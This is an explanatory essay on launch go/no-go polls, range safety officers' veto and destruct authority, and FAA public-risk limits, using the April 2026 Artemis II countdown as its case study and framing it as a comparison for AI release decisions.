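# Go/no-go polls and range safety authority in space launches, and what they suggest for AI release decisions

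## Who can stop a launch, and when

A go/no-go poll is a roll call that a launch team takes shortly before liftoff. Whoever runs the poll calls on each responsible position in turn (engines, spacecraft, weather and so on), and the person in that position answers "go" if ready to proceed and "no-go" if not. Range safety is a separate activity meant to protect the public from the rocket. At the main US launch sites, the people in charge of it work for the military, not the launch programme. They can keep a rocket on the ground or destroy it in flight.

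Go/no-go polls and range safety authority both exist so that someone other than the head of the project can stop it. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, face a similar decision when they consider releasing one. Rocketry has a much longer record of how the power to stop a project works under strain.

### Why a launch comes down to one moment

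A launch team can postpone for months while the rocket is in its assembly building, but on launch day it has a limited window, sometimes a very short one, because the destination is moving. A capsule bound for a space station has to catch up with the station and match its speed before the rocket runs out of fuel. The time available for this is called the phase window, according to Engadget's *How NASA knows when it's a 'go' for launch*. Flights to the Moon are also limited to certain dates. Artemis II, the NASA mission that sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, could launch on any day from 1 to 6 April, and the next available date was 30 April, according to National Space Society's *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review*. If the team had said no on the 6th, it would have had to wait more than three weeks to try again.

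Failed launch attempts also wear out the hardware. Lori Glaze, acting head of the NASA directorate responsible for the mission, told Space.com that each fuelling uses up a little of the tanks' life, so she wanted the next one to fall on a day when the team could launch (*NASA says its Artemis 2 moon rocket is all fixed up*). That is a sound engineering reason, and it adds to the schedule pressure to launch.

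Nobody can call a rocket back after liftoff. The space shuttle, which NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, had two solid-fuel boosters that nobody could shut down once they were lit, so under NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, the shuttle's countdown rules, the power to cut off a launch ended at booster ignition. After liftoff, the choices are to keep flying, to destroy the vehicle, or, if there is a crew, to get them away or bring them down early. Managers can still call off later steps in a mission. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026), Artemis II's managers polled again in flight before the engine burn that sent the crew towards the Moon, and a "no-go" would have kept the astronauts in orbit around the Earth.

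Members of the public bear some of the risk of a launch but have no part in the go/no-go poll. Those near the site or under the flight path risk injury from falling debris, toxic propellant or the blast wave of an explosion. A crew risks death. The owner of the payload (the satellite or probe that the rocket carries) risks losing years of work, and the launch company risks its rocket, its pad and perhaps its next contract.

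A range is the organisation and the facilities that track launches and protect the public from them. Space Systems Command, a branch of the US Space Force, operates the Eastern Range, around Cape Canaveral in Florida, and the Western Range, at Vandenberg in California. Its *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022) makes the range responsible for the safety of the public and of people in and around the launch area. The "range user", meaning whoever is launching, is responsible for the safety of its own crew and hardware, so a range officer's "go" does not mean that the officer has judged the launch safe for the astronauts.

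The range measures public risk in expected casualties, the average number of serious injuries and deaths a launch would cause among the public over many identical launches. The ordinary limit is one casualty in 10,000 launches for the public as a whole, and one in a million for any one person. For a government launch, the range commander may accept up to 100 times the collective limit on grounds of national need, and the head of Space Systems Command must approve anything higher. For a commercial launch, the commander cannot accept higher risk alone, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses such launches, must also grant relief.

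### From the readiness review to the destruct command

Stopping a launch is least disruptive weeks ahead, at a readiness review, where each team responsible for part of the mission reports on its state. NASA holds three of these reviews when it buys a commercial launch for one of its own spacecraft. Its directive *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005, revalidated April 2025) schedules them 30 to 60 days before launch, 3 to 12 days before, and no later than the day before. At the end of the last review, officials sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness. They include the programme manager, NASA's launch manager, the spacecraft's mission director, the launch company's representative, NASA's independent safety and engineering authorities, and an official from the range. Together they represent the launch buyer, the payload owner, the launch company and the public. The safety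 and engineering signatories belong to what NASA calls technical authority, a line of officials who approve technical requirements and waivers (recorded decisions to proceed despite an unmet requirement) independently of programme managers.

Artemis II had its flight readiness review on 12 March 2026. Astronomy's *Artemis 2 on track for April 1 launch* describes the review as the last major assessment before launch. According to 256 Today's *NASA officials say Artemis II remains on track for April launch*, Glaze said that every team polled "go" but that crews still had work to finish before the rocket returned to the pad. A "go" at this stage can therefore mean that a team expects to be ready. The review dealt largely with crew safety, and the four astronauts took part remotely from Houston (KWBU, 2026).

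Closer to the launch date, the decision passes to a mission management team, a group of senior managers who review the state of the mission. For Artemis II, the team met on the day the countdown clock started, and afterwards NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, declared the mission "go". Engineers had no open technical issues, and the weather forecast was 80 percent favourable, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026). These managers look after the whole mission, including the crew, and they also have to explain a missed launch date.

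By this time, written limits have already settled many of the questions. These limits, called launch commit criteria, are set before launch day, and the launch must meet them for the countdown to continue. NASA sets similar limits for earlier steps. For Artemis II, the launch director could decline to move the rocket to the pad if the forecast gave more than a 10 percent chance of lightning or sustained winds above 40 knots, according to Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026). Such limits protect the rocket. The range has its own criteria, which cover risks such as blast, toxic fumes, lightning, collision with objects in orbit, and ships or aircraft in the danger area (Space Systems Command, 2022). The range commander approves them for government launches and for licensed launches that rely on the range's safety services. Both kinds of criteria can include weather. Roeder and McNamara explain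 in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that the military weather squadron at the Cape evaluates the lightning criteria, which guard against natural and rocket-triggered strikes, and a separate set of weather limits that belongs to the launch operator.

For commercial launches that NASA buys, the agency's launch manager holds a poll about five minutes before liftoff. Everyone polled must say "go" before the terminal count, the last stretch of the countdown, can begin. The launch manager then passes NASA's "go" to the company's launch director, who runs the countdown and gives the final permission to launch. Once the terminal count starts, nobody may waive a mandatory constraint. In SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide*, the company's decision-makers at the consoles are the chief engineer, the mission manager and the launch director, and two range officers sit beside them, one for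 flight safety and one for ground safety.

A problem during the countdown usually leads first to a hold, which is a planned or unplanned pause in the countdown. If the team cannot solve the problem in time, it scrubs the launch, ending the attempt for the day. A hold is more likely to lead to a scrub if it comes late in the countdown. The glossary in Space Systems Command (2022) defines the "critical hold scrub point" as the time in the countdown when a hold would normally end the attempt.

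The team managing a mission decides to go, but other people can stop the launch, which Kennedy Space Center Visitor Complex's *Why Do Rockets Scrub?* leaves out when it attributes all launch decisions to that team. On Space Force ranges, the flight control officer, the pad safety officer and several other range officials may call a safety hold, as may the range user, an FAA representative at a licensed launch, and any responsible supervisor in charge of a launch operation. Space Systems Command also requires each launch system to have a holdfire, which lets range safety block the launch directly if a critical range system fails or the launch violates a mandatory safety criterion.

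The shuttle's countdown rules show how these powers narrow as liftoff approaches. Until 31 seconds before liftoff, anyone who wanted a hold asked the NASA test director, who managed the clock. Pressing a hold switch did not stop the clock at once; the count continued to the next of several fixed points, such as five or four minutes before launch. After the 31-second mark a hold was no longer possible, and the computer treated any press of a hold switch as an order to cut off the launch. The range's own switch stopped working ten seconds before liftoff. After that, the range could only ask by voice for a cutoff from the operator of the launch sequencer, the software that ran the final minutes. NASA required the operator to press the cutoff switch without weighing the request, and there would have been no time to weigh it.

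After liftoff, the only way left to stop a launch is to destroy the rocket. A flight termination system does this by ending the rocket's powered flight on command, usually with explosive charges. When the command comes from the ground, the decision is made by a range safety officer, called the mission flight control officer on the Eastern Range. This officer answers directly to the range commander or the commander's representative for that decision and for holds when a launch breaks range safety limits. Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight safety system instead, in which an onboard computer applies the destruct rules without a human command. Both arrangements are meant to protect people on the ground, at sea and in the air. The range's responsibility for a launch to orbit ends when the vehicle reaches a sustainable orbit.

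### Three kinds of refusal

The effect of a "no-go" depends on who says it and what authority the rules give that person. A binding veto is a refusal that the person running the project cannot override. An escalation right is weaker because it only lets someone take an objection to a higher official, who may overrule it. A rule can also stop the countdown automatically, without anyone objecting.

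The FAA has the clearest binding veto over a commercial launch. It may prohibit, suspend or immediately end a licensed launch before flight if it finds a danger to public health and safety, to property, or to national security or foreign policy interests. When a launch company asks for an exemption from the FAA's safety regulations at a federal range, the FAA and the range's safety office review the request together, and neither may overrule the other's denial. The range commander's refusal also binds the launch company, based on the commander's authority over public safety in a government launch and on the company's agreement with the range in a licensed one. Under that agreement, the commander can stop the launch if the range is "not ready to support" it.

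The launch company cannot overrule the range's "no", but the range commander may waive any requirement in the range safety manual for a particular mission, based on national or mission needs. The safety staff can process waivers during the countdown and write them up afterwards. The range also has reasons to consider its customers' interests, since they pay the full cost of the safety support they receive and the chief of safety has a duty not to impose "undue or overly restrictive requirements" on them. Any pressure to reverse a "no" would therefore have to go up the range's own chain of command.

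Escalation rights are common inside launch organisations. Space Systems Command requires every range user to appoint a qualified system safety specialist with direct access to the programme manager. This guarantees the specialist a hearing but leaves the programme manager in charge. An escalation right can be hard to tell from a veto in the written rules. NASA's directive for commercial launches requires a "go" from everyone in the final poll, which on paper gives each of them a veto. But the directive has no procedure for overruling a "no-go" and no protection for the person who gives one, so it is unclear what happens when a more senior manager disagrees and the team polls again.

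According to *Ground Launch Sequencer (GLS) Functional Description*, the shuttle's launch software automatically suspended the countdown whenever a measurement violated a written limit. In the last 31 seconds, a violation ended the attempt and started the steps that made the vehicle safe. Stopping therefore did not depend on an engineer speaking up, and a manager could not persuade anyone to continue at that moment. The autonomous flight safety system has the same property in flight. The weakness is that the software can stop a launch only for reasons people foresaw when they wrote the limits. People also decide what to do about a violation once the countdown has stopped.

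All of these powers are easy to use when nothing depends on the date. They are harder to use under schedule pressure, meaning any push to proceed that comes from dates, money, politics or competition rather than from evidence of readiness. AI developers face this pressure too, and they also rely on people and written thresholds to determine when a model is not ready. Which of the three kinds of refusal still works under schedule pressure, and does the answer help with AI releases?

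## Artemis II, April 2026: a countdown with the range at no-go

At about 4:30 p.m. on 1 April 2026, less than two hours before Artemis II was due to lift off, a fault left the Eastern Range unable to send the rocket a destruct command. The launch team continued the countdown while engineers worked on the problem, and the rocket left the pad at 6:35, 11 minutes late.

NASA had strong reasons to want a launch that evening. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, had posted "Tomorrow, we launch" the night before, as IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis II Delayed?* (2026) reported. President Trump had announced the launch time to the minute, according to KTVU's *Watch live*. In CNN's *NASA Says Battery Issue Will Not Affect Today's Launch* (2026), correspondent Pete Muntean said the weather looked much worse for the next three days. NASA had already missed its February and March launch dates.

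### From February to April

Hydrogen leaks led NASA to move the Artemis II launch from February to March. On 2 February the launch team held a wet dress rehearsal, a practice countdown in which it fills the rocket's tanks. About an hour in, sensors detected leaking hydrogen. The team dealt with that leak, but another appeared when it began to pressurise the tank, and the team never finished the test, according to Byrne's *NASA delays the launch of Artemis II lunar mission* (2026). NASA decided to repeat the rehearsal before putting anyone on board.

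The second rehearsal, on 19 February, went well, and the next day NASA said it could launch as early as 6 March. Astronomy's *Artemis 2 launch delayed again* (2026) reported that a day later engineers found a fault in the flow of helium to the upper stage, and NASA said it would take the rocket off the pad. The rocket uses helium to pressurise its tanks. Engineers traced the fault to a seal where a line from the launch tower joins the upper stage, and fitted a modified seal.

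Neither delay seems to have required anyone to stand up to a manager. Instruments detected the hydrogen leak, which made it hard to dispute.

The range's requirements also shaped these weeks. While the rocket was indoors, technicians put new batteries in its flight termination system and then had to retest the system from end to end to satisfy the Eastern Range, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NASA finds source of Artemis II problem that forced rollback*. They also replaced an electrical harness in the system, and the return to the pad slipped from 19 to 20 March, NASA (2026) reported. For Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of 2022, the range limited its certification of the flight termination system to 25 days, and in early September NASA said that it would need to take the rocket back indoors to reset the batteries before the next attempt. Because NASA planned around such requirements,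 nobody had to call a hold to enforce them.

### Two clocks and three planned holds

The mission management team gave its "go" on 30 March, two days before launch. John Honeycutt, whom Byrne had identified in February as the manager of the rocket programme, chaired the team. The "go" allowed the countdown to start, at 4:44 that afternoon, but did not commit anyone to launching. The mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, had told reporters the day before that "not for one second do we have an expectation that we are going", SpacePolicyOnline reported.

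A NASA countdown uses two clocks. L-minus time is the actual time left before the planned liftoff, and it never stops. T-minus time tracks the sequence of launch tasks, and it stops during a hold. The schedule that NASA (2026) published beforehand had three long planned holds:

- 2 hours 45 minutes, starting about twelve and a half hours before liftoff
- 1 hour 10 minutes, starting about five hours before liftoff, when the tanks are full
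- 30 minutes, with the T clock stopped at ten minutes

When the first hold ended, the T clock read 8 hours 10 minutes, but liftoff was 9 hours 50 minutes away because two holds totaling 1 hour 40 minutes remained.

Planned holds give the team time to catch up without changing the launch time. They probably also make it easier to raise a problem, since the clock has already stopped and nobody has to ask for a delay.

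During the first hold, the team decided whether to fuel the rocket. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson gave the "go" at 7:33 a.m., according to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), a running log of the day. Until then, the team could have stopped without using up any of the tanks' life. NASA had decided against a third rehearsal, so this was the first fuelling with the modified seal. It went smoothly, and the astronauts began boarding at about 2:30 p.m.

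### The range says "no-go"

NASA commentator Derrol Nail announced the range problem at about 4:30 p.m., according to Scientific American. The fault was in the ground equipment that communicates with the flight termination system. CNN Portugal's *NASA já resolveu problema que estava a colocar em risco o lançamento* (2026) confirmed that the problem was with the range, not the rocket.

At 5:00 p.m. NASA wrote in its log that the launch would be "no-go" without assurance that the system would work. NASA added in the same entry that the countdown was continuing and that engineers had found a way to check the system. Nail told viewers that "the range is no-go, but that is not stopping us from moving forward". IBTimes UK, which quoted him, also claimed that the team had halted the countdown. That appears to be a mistake, since NASA's log and CNN's *Mission to the Moon Artemis II Launch* (2026)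 both show the clock running throughout.

To fix the problem, an operator went to the assembly building to fetch equipment from the space shuttle era that could communicate with the flight termination system, KTVU reported. CNN announced on air at about 5:11 that the range problem was over. NASA confirmed this in its log at 5:15, adding that a "confidence test" had checked that the hardware was ready. About 40 minutes passed between Nail's announcement and the repair.

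Meanwhile, technicians had closed the outer hatch over the crew capsule with the astronauts inside. They left the pad before 6:00 p.m.

The launch team could carry on with steps such as closing a hatch because the range needed a working destruct link only for liftoff. The team would not arm the flight termination system until four and a half minutes before launch. The launch window ran from 6:24 to 8:24, so the engineers could have worked on the fault well into the evening. Stopping everything at 4:30 would have used up time without making anyone safer.

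Continuing the countdown has a drawback, though, because a scrub wastes more work after each finished step. If the repair had failed, the range would have had to stay "no-go" with a crew aboard a fuelled rocket and everyone else ready. But the fault was fixed more than an hour before the window opened, and there is no sign that anyone asked the range to accept less than a working link. Artemis II is therefore a good example of a launch team respecting a range's condition, but a weak test of whether the range would have kept to it under real pressure.

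Engineers handled another problem that afternoon differently. A sensor on a battery in the launch abort system, which pulls the crew capsule away from a failing rocket, showed a higher temperature than expected. By 5:57 they believed that the sensor was at fault and that the launch could go ahead. NASA's log mentions no test of the sensor. So the engineers' judgement was enough to settle a question about the crew's escape system, while the range required a demonstration to settle its question about public safety. The battery reading may well have been easier to explain, but the difference in the standard of proof matters, because doubt delays a launch if a team must show that a system works, but not if someone must show that it doesn't.

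### The poll before the final ten minutes

NASA had planned the launch poll for 6:07, 17 minutes before the scheduled liftoff, but it took place about a quarter of an hour late. According to the 6:19 log entry, the team had extended the last planned hold so that engineers could finish their preparations. Muntean, who was listening to NASA's commentary, thought the team had lost the rocket's telemetry, the data it sends to the ground.

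CNN broadcast the poll, which had two rounds. In the first, the NASA test director, who runs the control room, polled ten positions, including the test conductors for the Orion capsule and the rocket, the safety console, the launch project engineer, the flight director in Houston and the crew's commander. CNN's transcriber heard one position as "Rock", which was probably the range. All ten answered "go", and the test director told Blackwell-Thompson that the team was ready.

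She then held her own poll, calling on the chief engineers, the chief safety officers, the range's weather officer, the chair of the mission management team and finally the crew. All of them said "go". NASA logged the poll at 6:22.

Just before the first round, a controller had reported a "clear board" to the test director, meaning that no open problems remained, so the team had resolved its problems before the poll. Most of the arguing happens out of the public's hearing. Phil Weber, the lead launch project engineer for Artemis I, and his colleagues told NASASpaceflight, a news site, in 2020 that when something unexpected happens, the project engineers discuss it on recorded voice channels with specialists from Houston, from Huntsville in Alabama and from the manufacturers. Weber said he had never known a countdown without at least one such problem.

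A unanimous "go" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because it means that nobody has an objection they are still willing to make. An engineer who lost an argument on a private channel an hour earlier would have to reopen it during the roll call, with the whole team listening.

### Stopping in the last ten minutes

At 6:25 the ground launch sequencer took over the countdown. The launch team could still stop the clock, but a later stop would lose more time. NASA's rules for Artemis II were as follows:

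| Time left on the T clock | What happens if the team stops |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (planned hold) | The team can extend the hold within the launch window |
| 6 minutes | The team can wait for the rest of the window, less the 6 minutes it needs to launch |
| Between 6 minutes and 1 minute 30 seconds | The team can wait up to 3 minutes; after that, the clock goes back to 10 minutes |
| Between 1 minute 30 seconds and 30 seconds | The clock goes back to 10 minutes, if enough of the window remains |
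| Less than 30 seconds | The attempt is over for the day |

With 30 seconds left, an automated launch sequencer takes control. The main engines start about six seconds before liftoff, and the solid boosters light at zero. Because Artemis II launched early in its window, the team had time to reset the countdown to ten minutes and try again several times. Without a long window, any stop in the last minute and a half would have delayed the launch by at least a day.

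### Can any console call a hold?

Under the launch commit criteria that NASA applied to shuttle flights from the late 1990s, three positions had a hold switch: the test director, the integration console (where the project engineers sat) and a console shared by range safety and cargo. Everyone else had to ask for a hold, so it is only partly true that anyone at a console can stop a launch, as people often say.

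Pressing a switch stopped the count only at the next fixed point, so if someone had pressed one with four and a half minutes left, the clock would have run for another 30 seconds.

Engineers without a switch could ask aloud for a hold, but the rules did not require the test director to grant it. From nine minutes before launch, they could instead ask for a cutoff, which ended the count and which the sequencer's operator had to carry out. An engineer with a worry at five minutes could therefore force a cutoff but not a hold. Anyone unsure of their evidence would probably have asked for the hold.

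In the last 31 seconds, only a cutoff could stop the countdown. Former astronaut Cady Coleman described to CNN a cutoff on her 1999 shuttle mission, which carried the Chandra X-ray telescope. About eight seconds before liftoff, a young engineer saw a reading that suggested a hydrogen leak. His instructions were to wait for a second reading before stopping the launch, but he knew the engines would light if he waited, so he stopped it after the first. Coleman said NASA later rewrote the criterion to reflect his decision.

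This is one astronaut's recollection, but it fits the written rules. The engineer did not need a manager's agreement, and nobody had time to talk him out of it, but he had to be willing to break his own instructions.

The common claim is true if "call a hold" means "speak up and be heard", but for the shuttle it was wrong if the phrase meant "stop the clock". It was closest to literally true in the last nine minutes, when any member of the launch team could ask for a cutoff and expect to get one.

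### Whom the launch director can overrule

Weber described the launch director as "at the top of the pyramid" of the launch control team. The test director, the test conductors and the engineers at the consoles all work under her. When the test director wants to try a fix, he asks the launch project engineer to agree, and the engineer says yes or no over the voice channel. Weber did not say that a "no" is final. It seems the launch director could overrule any of these people, but if the objection concerned an unmet launch commit criterion, she would need a waiver approved by others.

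The chief engineers and chief safety officers belong to NASA's technical authority, so she cannot order them to say "go". But the mission management team, which includes programme managers as well as safety and engineering officials, ranks above her. A chief engineer who disagreed with her could presumably take the dispute to that team, where managers with a stake in the launch date would help decide it.

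The management team can also declare a "no-go" itself, and she cannot launch if it does. Weber did not say whether the team could overrule her "no-go".

She has no authority over the automated sequencer in the last 30 seconds of the countdown, when a stop ends the attempt even if she disagrees with the reason. She also cannot overrule the range, which reports to the Space Force. On 1 April, NASA therefore had to repair the link or stay on the ground.

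## The power to destroy a rocket in flight

The link that engineers repaired on 1 April 2026 lets a military officer destroy a NASA rocket in flight, even with astronauts aboard. The US armed forces had that power over rockets before NASA existed.

### From White Sands to Apollo

On 29 May 1947 the US Army launched a modified V-2, a German wartime missile, from White Sands in New Mexico. It was supposed to fly north over open desert, but it flew south over El Paso, Texas, and crashed outside Ciudad Juárez in Mexico, killing no one. Safety crews at White Sands could shut off a V-2's engine by radio, but nobody did so in time to keep this one inside the United States. Accounts differ on why. One explanation is that a cutoff would have dropped the rocket on El Paso, which would have made holding back the safer choice, but it is uncertain whether the safety officer reasoned that way at the time.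 Either way, an officer has to act while the rocket is still short of the people it threatens.

The Air Force took charge of range safety at Cape Canaveral when it launched the first rocket there in 1950, according to *Moonport*, a NASA history of the Apollo launch facilities. Its main worry was that a stray rocket would land in a populated area. When NASA began launching from the Cape, the Air Force wanted each mission's trajectory and impact point in advance, and it required radio receivers on every powered stage so that its officers could send a destruct signal.

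NASA had its own engineers and safety experts, so it and the Air Force needed to settle who had final authority. The Webb-McNamara Agreement of 17 January 1963, between NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, confirmed that the Air Force could require destruct systems on NASA's rockets as well as on military ones. The Air Force had authority from liftoff until the vehicle reached orbit. A second agreement that June made NASA responsible for ground safety inside its own space centre and left flight safety with the Air Force.

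The two sides were already arguing about the Apollo spacecraft. The range required a way to shut down and destroy every stage, and it counted the spacecraft, which had its own engine and propellant, as a stage. In March 1962 NASA's centre in Houston asked for a waiver, because its engineers did not want astronauts to carry explosives to the Moon. They feared that a stray signal might set off the charges, or that the charges might explode during docking. Late in the climb to orbit, the crew would also depend on the spacecraft's engine to escape from a failing rocket, and the engineers did not want a destruct system near that engine.

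The range said it would severely restrict Apollo flights if the spacecraft had no destruct system. Adolf Knothe, the range safety chief at NASA's launch centre, began calculations to show that blowing up the rocket's three stages would also destroy the spacecraft's propellant. The Air Force was not persuaded, since the spacecraft might still fall back on the Cape. It pointed out that NASA could build a destruct system that the crew would drop once clear of the coast. Knothe saw "no absolutely objective answer to this dilemma".

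In November 1963 the two sides agreed that the contractor would prepare a destruct system for the spacecraft, but NASA reopened the question the next year. It argued, among other things, that a 120-pound system would need about 1,700 pounds of extra thrust from the rocket. In September 1964 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, formally requested a waiver. General Leighton Davis, who by then commanded the Air Force's national ranges, told the range to go along with it.

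The range's refusal held for two and a half years, while NASA was racing to land on the Moon, until Davis, an Air Force general, withdrew it. NASA could never overrule the range, but it could appeal to the range's superiors. Withdrawing the refusal may have been reasonable, since the rocket's own stages kept their destruct systems and the weight and docking problems were real. It is unclear, though, whether Davis changed his mind about the danger or gave way to the programme.

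### Destruct lines and the two commands

An officer deciding whether to destroy a rocket needs to know where it would land as well as where it is. A rocket can be over empty ocean and still be on course to hit a town. The range's computer therefore uses tracking data to continually recalculate where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Range safety staff call this the instantaneous impact point. It starts close to the pad, moves downrange faster and faster as the rocket gains speed, and disappears when the rocket reaches orbit, because the rocket would no longer fall back to Earth.

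The Apollo-era display had destruct lines on either side of the planned path, which showed how far the impact point could stray without endangering life or property. The officer had no need to act as long as the impact point stayed between them.

The lines must be some distance from the people they protect, because stopping a rocket takes time. Suppose the impact point is moving towards a town at 5 kilometres a second, and the officer and the equipment together need 4 seconds to react. The line must then be at least 20 kilometres from the town, plus a margin for wind-blown debris. If the line is too far out, though, the officer would have to destroy rockets that threatened nobody.

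NASA had to supply evidence of where a healthy rocket might go. No two rockets of the same model fly identically, because their engines differ slightly and the wind changes. *Moonport* reports that NASA's launch staff calculated a corridor for Apollo that a normal rocket would stay inside 99.73 percent of the time. About 3 in 1,000 normal flights would therefore leave the corridor.

If the rocket failed or crossed a destruct line, the officer sent two commands. The arming command cut off fuel to the engines and prepared the explosives. After a built-in delay, the second command set off small charges that ruptured the propellant tanks. The propellants then mixed and burned in the air, leaving less to explode on the ground. Engine cutoff alone would have let the rocket fall in one piece with propellant still in its tanks.

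Space Systems Command allows the range to let a malfunctioning rocket keep flying, so that engineers can collect as much data as possible, until it poses an unacceptable risk to the public or nobody can control it any longer. The FAA is stricter about this on the commercial launches it licenses. Once a rocket can no longer complete a useful mission, the company must not let continued flight increase the risk to people outside the areas the company controls, and the FAA does not count gathering data about a failure as a useful mission.

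The range's safety office and the launching organisation write the termination criteria together. Anything the standard manual does not cover goes into the mission rules, a written agreement between the launching organisation and the range commander. A programme can therefore argue for months before a flight about where to put a destruct line, and that is the time to object to the rules. Kurt Debus, who headed NASA's launch centre, raised an objection of this kind in 1962, when he complained that NASA and its contractors did not know how the Air Force calculated its destruct areas.

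### Why the programme cannot cancel the order

The head of Space Systems Command delegates authority over public safety at each Space Force range to the range's commander. The commander's deputy for operations supplies the certified officers who send destruct commands. A separate safety office writes the rules for when those officers should act and monitors them in practice sessions before each mission.

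The launch programme is outside this chain of command, so a launch director cannot order the officer to hold back. The range's ground equipment sends the destruct signal to receivers on the rocket. Space Systems Command also treats any hardware or software that could prevent the officer from ending a flight as a critical part of the safety system, so the range must approve it. The system must be built so that no single failure can destroy the rocket by accident or leave the officer unable to monitor or destroy it.

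The separation between the range commander and the customer is weakest when the Space Force is the customer. Space Systems Command runs the ranges and also buys or manages some of the programmes that launch from them, so the commander and the customer can report to the same general. NASA and SpaceX launches do not have this problem.

Launches also do not always require an officer from outside the company. For licensed launches, the FAA requires a company to define who may issue abort commands, but that person need not be independent of the company. The company must also appoint a safety official with direct access to its mission director. The mission director gives the final approval to proceed and must ensure that the official's concerns are addressed. This right to escalate concerns is much weaker than the authority of an officer on a Space Force range.

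When a rocket carries a crew, the power to destroy it is also a power over the crew's lives. In the 1960s, officials at NASA's launch centre wanted the launch operations director to be able to abort a crewed flight in its first ten seconds. The astronauts objected that the director might choose a bad moment for them or the spacecraft, and they won. The director could switch on an abort light in the cabin, but the crew would decide whether to fire their capsule's escape system. Early in an Apollo flight, the crew could therefore escape before an officer destroyed the vehicle.

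The space shuttle had no such escape system, but its solid boosters carried destruct charges that an Air Force officer could set off from the ground. If a shuttle had headed for a city with its boosters burning, destroying them would almost certainly have killed the astronauts. An officer destroyed Challenger's two boosters in 1986, after the shuttle had broken up. The justification for this power is that astronauts accept the risk of a flight and the people of a coastal town do not. The officer still has good reason to hesitate, which is one reason to agree on the rules before anyone is aboard.

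### How much risk the public may bear

The officer's destruct lines depend on how much danger a launch is allowed to impose on people who gain nothing from it. The FAA decides this for commercial launches in Part 450 of its regulations. In March, FAA (2026) announced that all launch and reentry licensing now falls under Part 450, which replaced four older rules. The limits below come from *Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, as they stood in August 2026.

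| At risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, outside aircraft | 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | 1 chance in 1 million of becoming a casualty |
| Neighbouring operations personnel as a group | 2 expected casualties in 10,000 launches |
| Any one of those personnel | 1 chance in 100,000 of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1 chance in 1 million of a hit by dangerous debris |
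| An asset critical to the national interest | 1 chance in 1,000 of losing its function |
| A critical payload | 1 chance in 10,000 of losing its function |

Neighbouring operations personnel are people who have essential work near the pad but are not part of the launch. They are trained and know the risks, and the FAA lets a launch expose them to more danger than the general public.

The figure for the public as a whole combines the risks from falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety points out that it is an average number of casualties, not the probability that someone gets hurt. A launch with a 1 in a million chance of injuring 100 people has the same expected casualties as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person.

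According to Space Systems Command, the range aims for a launch to put the public at no greater risk than ordinary aircraft flying overhead. That helps explain why the limits are so low. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people on the ground are used to aircraft and have some say, through their governments, over where airports go.

The FAA requires a termination system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence wherever a failure could be severe enough. The equipment on the rocket and any equipment on the ground must each meet this requirement. Space Systems Command sets the same figures and specifies that the ground equipment must meet them over a four-hour period.

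These numbers would be very hard to prove by testing alone. If a system has a 0.999 chance of working, the probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent only after about 2,995 tests. No launch company would destroy that many rockets in testing, so Space Systems Command relies on a combination of design rules and tests that engineers believe will achieve 0.999, such as duplicate components and trials of individual parts under harsh conditions.

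### A worked example

Suppose a rocket has a 0.02 chance of failing, and a failed rocket has a 0.05 chance of hitting a populated area if nobody stops it. The populated area has 100 people per square kilometre. The wreckage would kill or seriously injure anyone inside a 1,000-square-metre area, which engineers call the casualty area.

A thousand square metres is 0.001 square kilometres, so a hit would harm 0.1 people on average. Multiplying everything together gives the expected casualties for the launch:

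0.02 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.0001

This is exactly the FAA's limit for the public as a whole, 1 casualty in 10,000 launches. If the rocket were slightly less reliable or the town slightly more crowded, the company would have to reduce the risk in some other way before launching.

Now suppose the rocket has a termination system that works 999 times in 1,000 and always keeps the wreckage away from people when it works. The rocket can reach the populated area only if the termination system fails too, so expected casualties fall by a factor of 1,000, to 0.0000001 per launch, or 1 per 10 million launches. If the system needs equipment both on the ground and on the rocket, and each part works 999 times in 1,000, both work about 998 times in 1,000, and expected casualties are about 2 per 10 million launches.

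That improvement is an optimistic estimate for two reasons. Debris from a destroyed rocket may still hit a ship or someone near the pad, and the termination system can fail. The FAA therefore requires companies to calculate the risk both when the system works and when it fails. It also requires them to set limits that avoid ending a flight when that would endanger more of the public than letting the rocket continue. The safety officer may have faced this problem over El Paso in 1947.

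The other difficulty is that the 0.999 figure covers only the equipment, not an officer who acts late or a destruct line in the wrong place. If the order came too late or never came in 1 out of 100 dangerous failures, that alone would cause 1 expected casualty in a million launches, ten times as many as the equipment's failures cause in the example above. Better receivers and batteries would not prevent those casualties. On Ariane 5 in 2018 and Starship in 2023, the weakness was in how and when termination happened.

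The calculation also depends on the 0.02, the number a company has most reason to underestimate. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the FAA requires companies to consider the record of earlier rockets that other developers built in similar circumstances. A new company therefore cannot assume that its first rocket will be as reliable as a mature one.

Even with a good failure estimate, the FAA separately assesses how bad a failure would be. Its measure is conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. In the example it is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. A company that relies on ending flights early needs the 0.999 termination system if any foreseeable type of failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average outside the areas it controls. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the FAA accepts a less demanding design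 standard.

As an average over the whole flight, 0.005 would put the example in the less demanding category, but the FAA applies the test to each significant part of the flight. If a failure during one stretch of the climb had a 0.5 chance of hitting the populated area, the figure for that stretch would be 0.05, and the company would need the 0.999 system despite the lower average.

### When a computer gives the order

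A rocket with an autonomous flight safety system carries its own tracking equipment and a computer that compares the rocket's position with the limits for that flight, so no officer sits at a console with a destruct switch.

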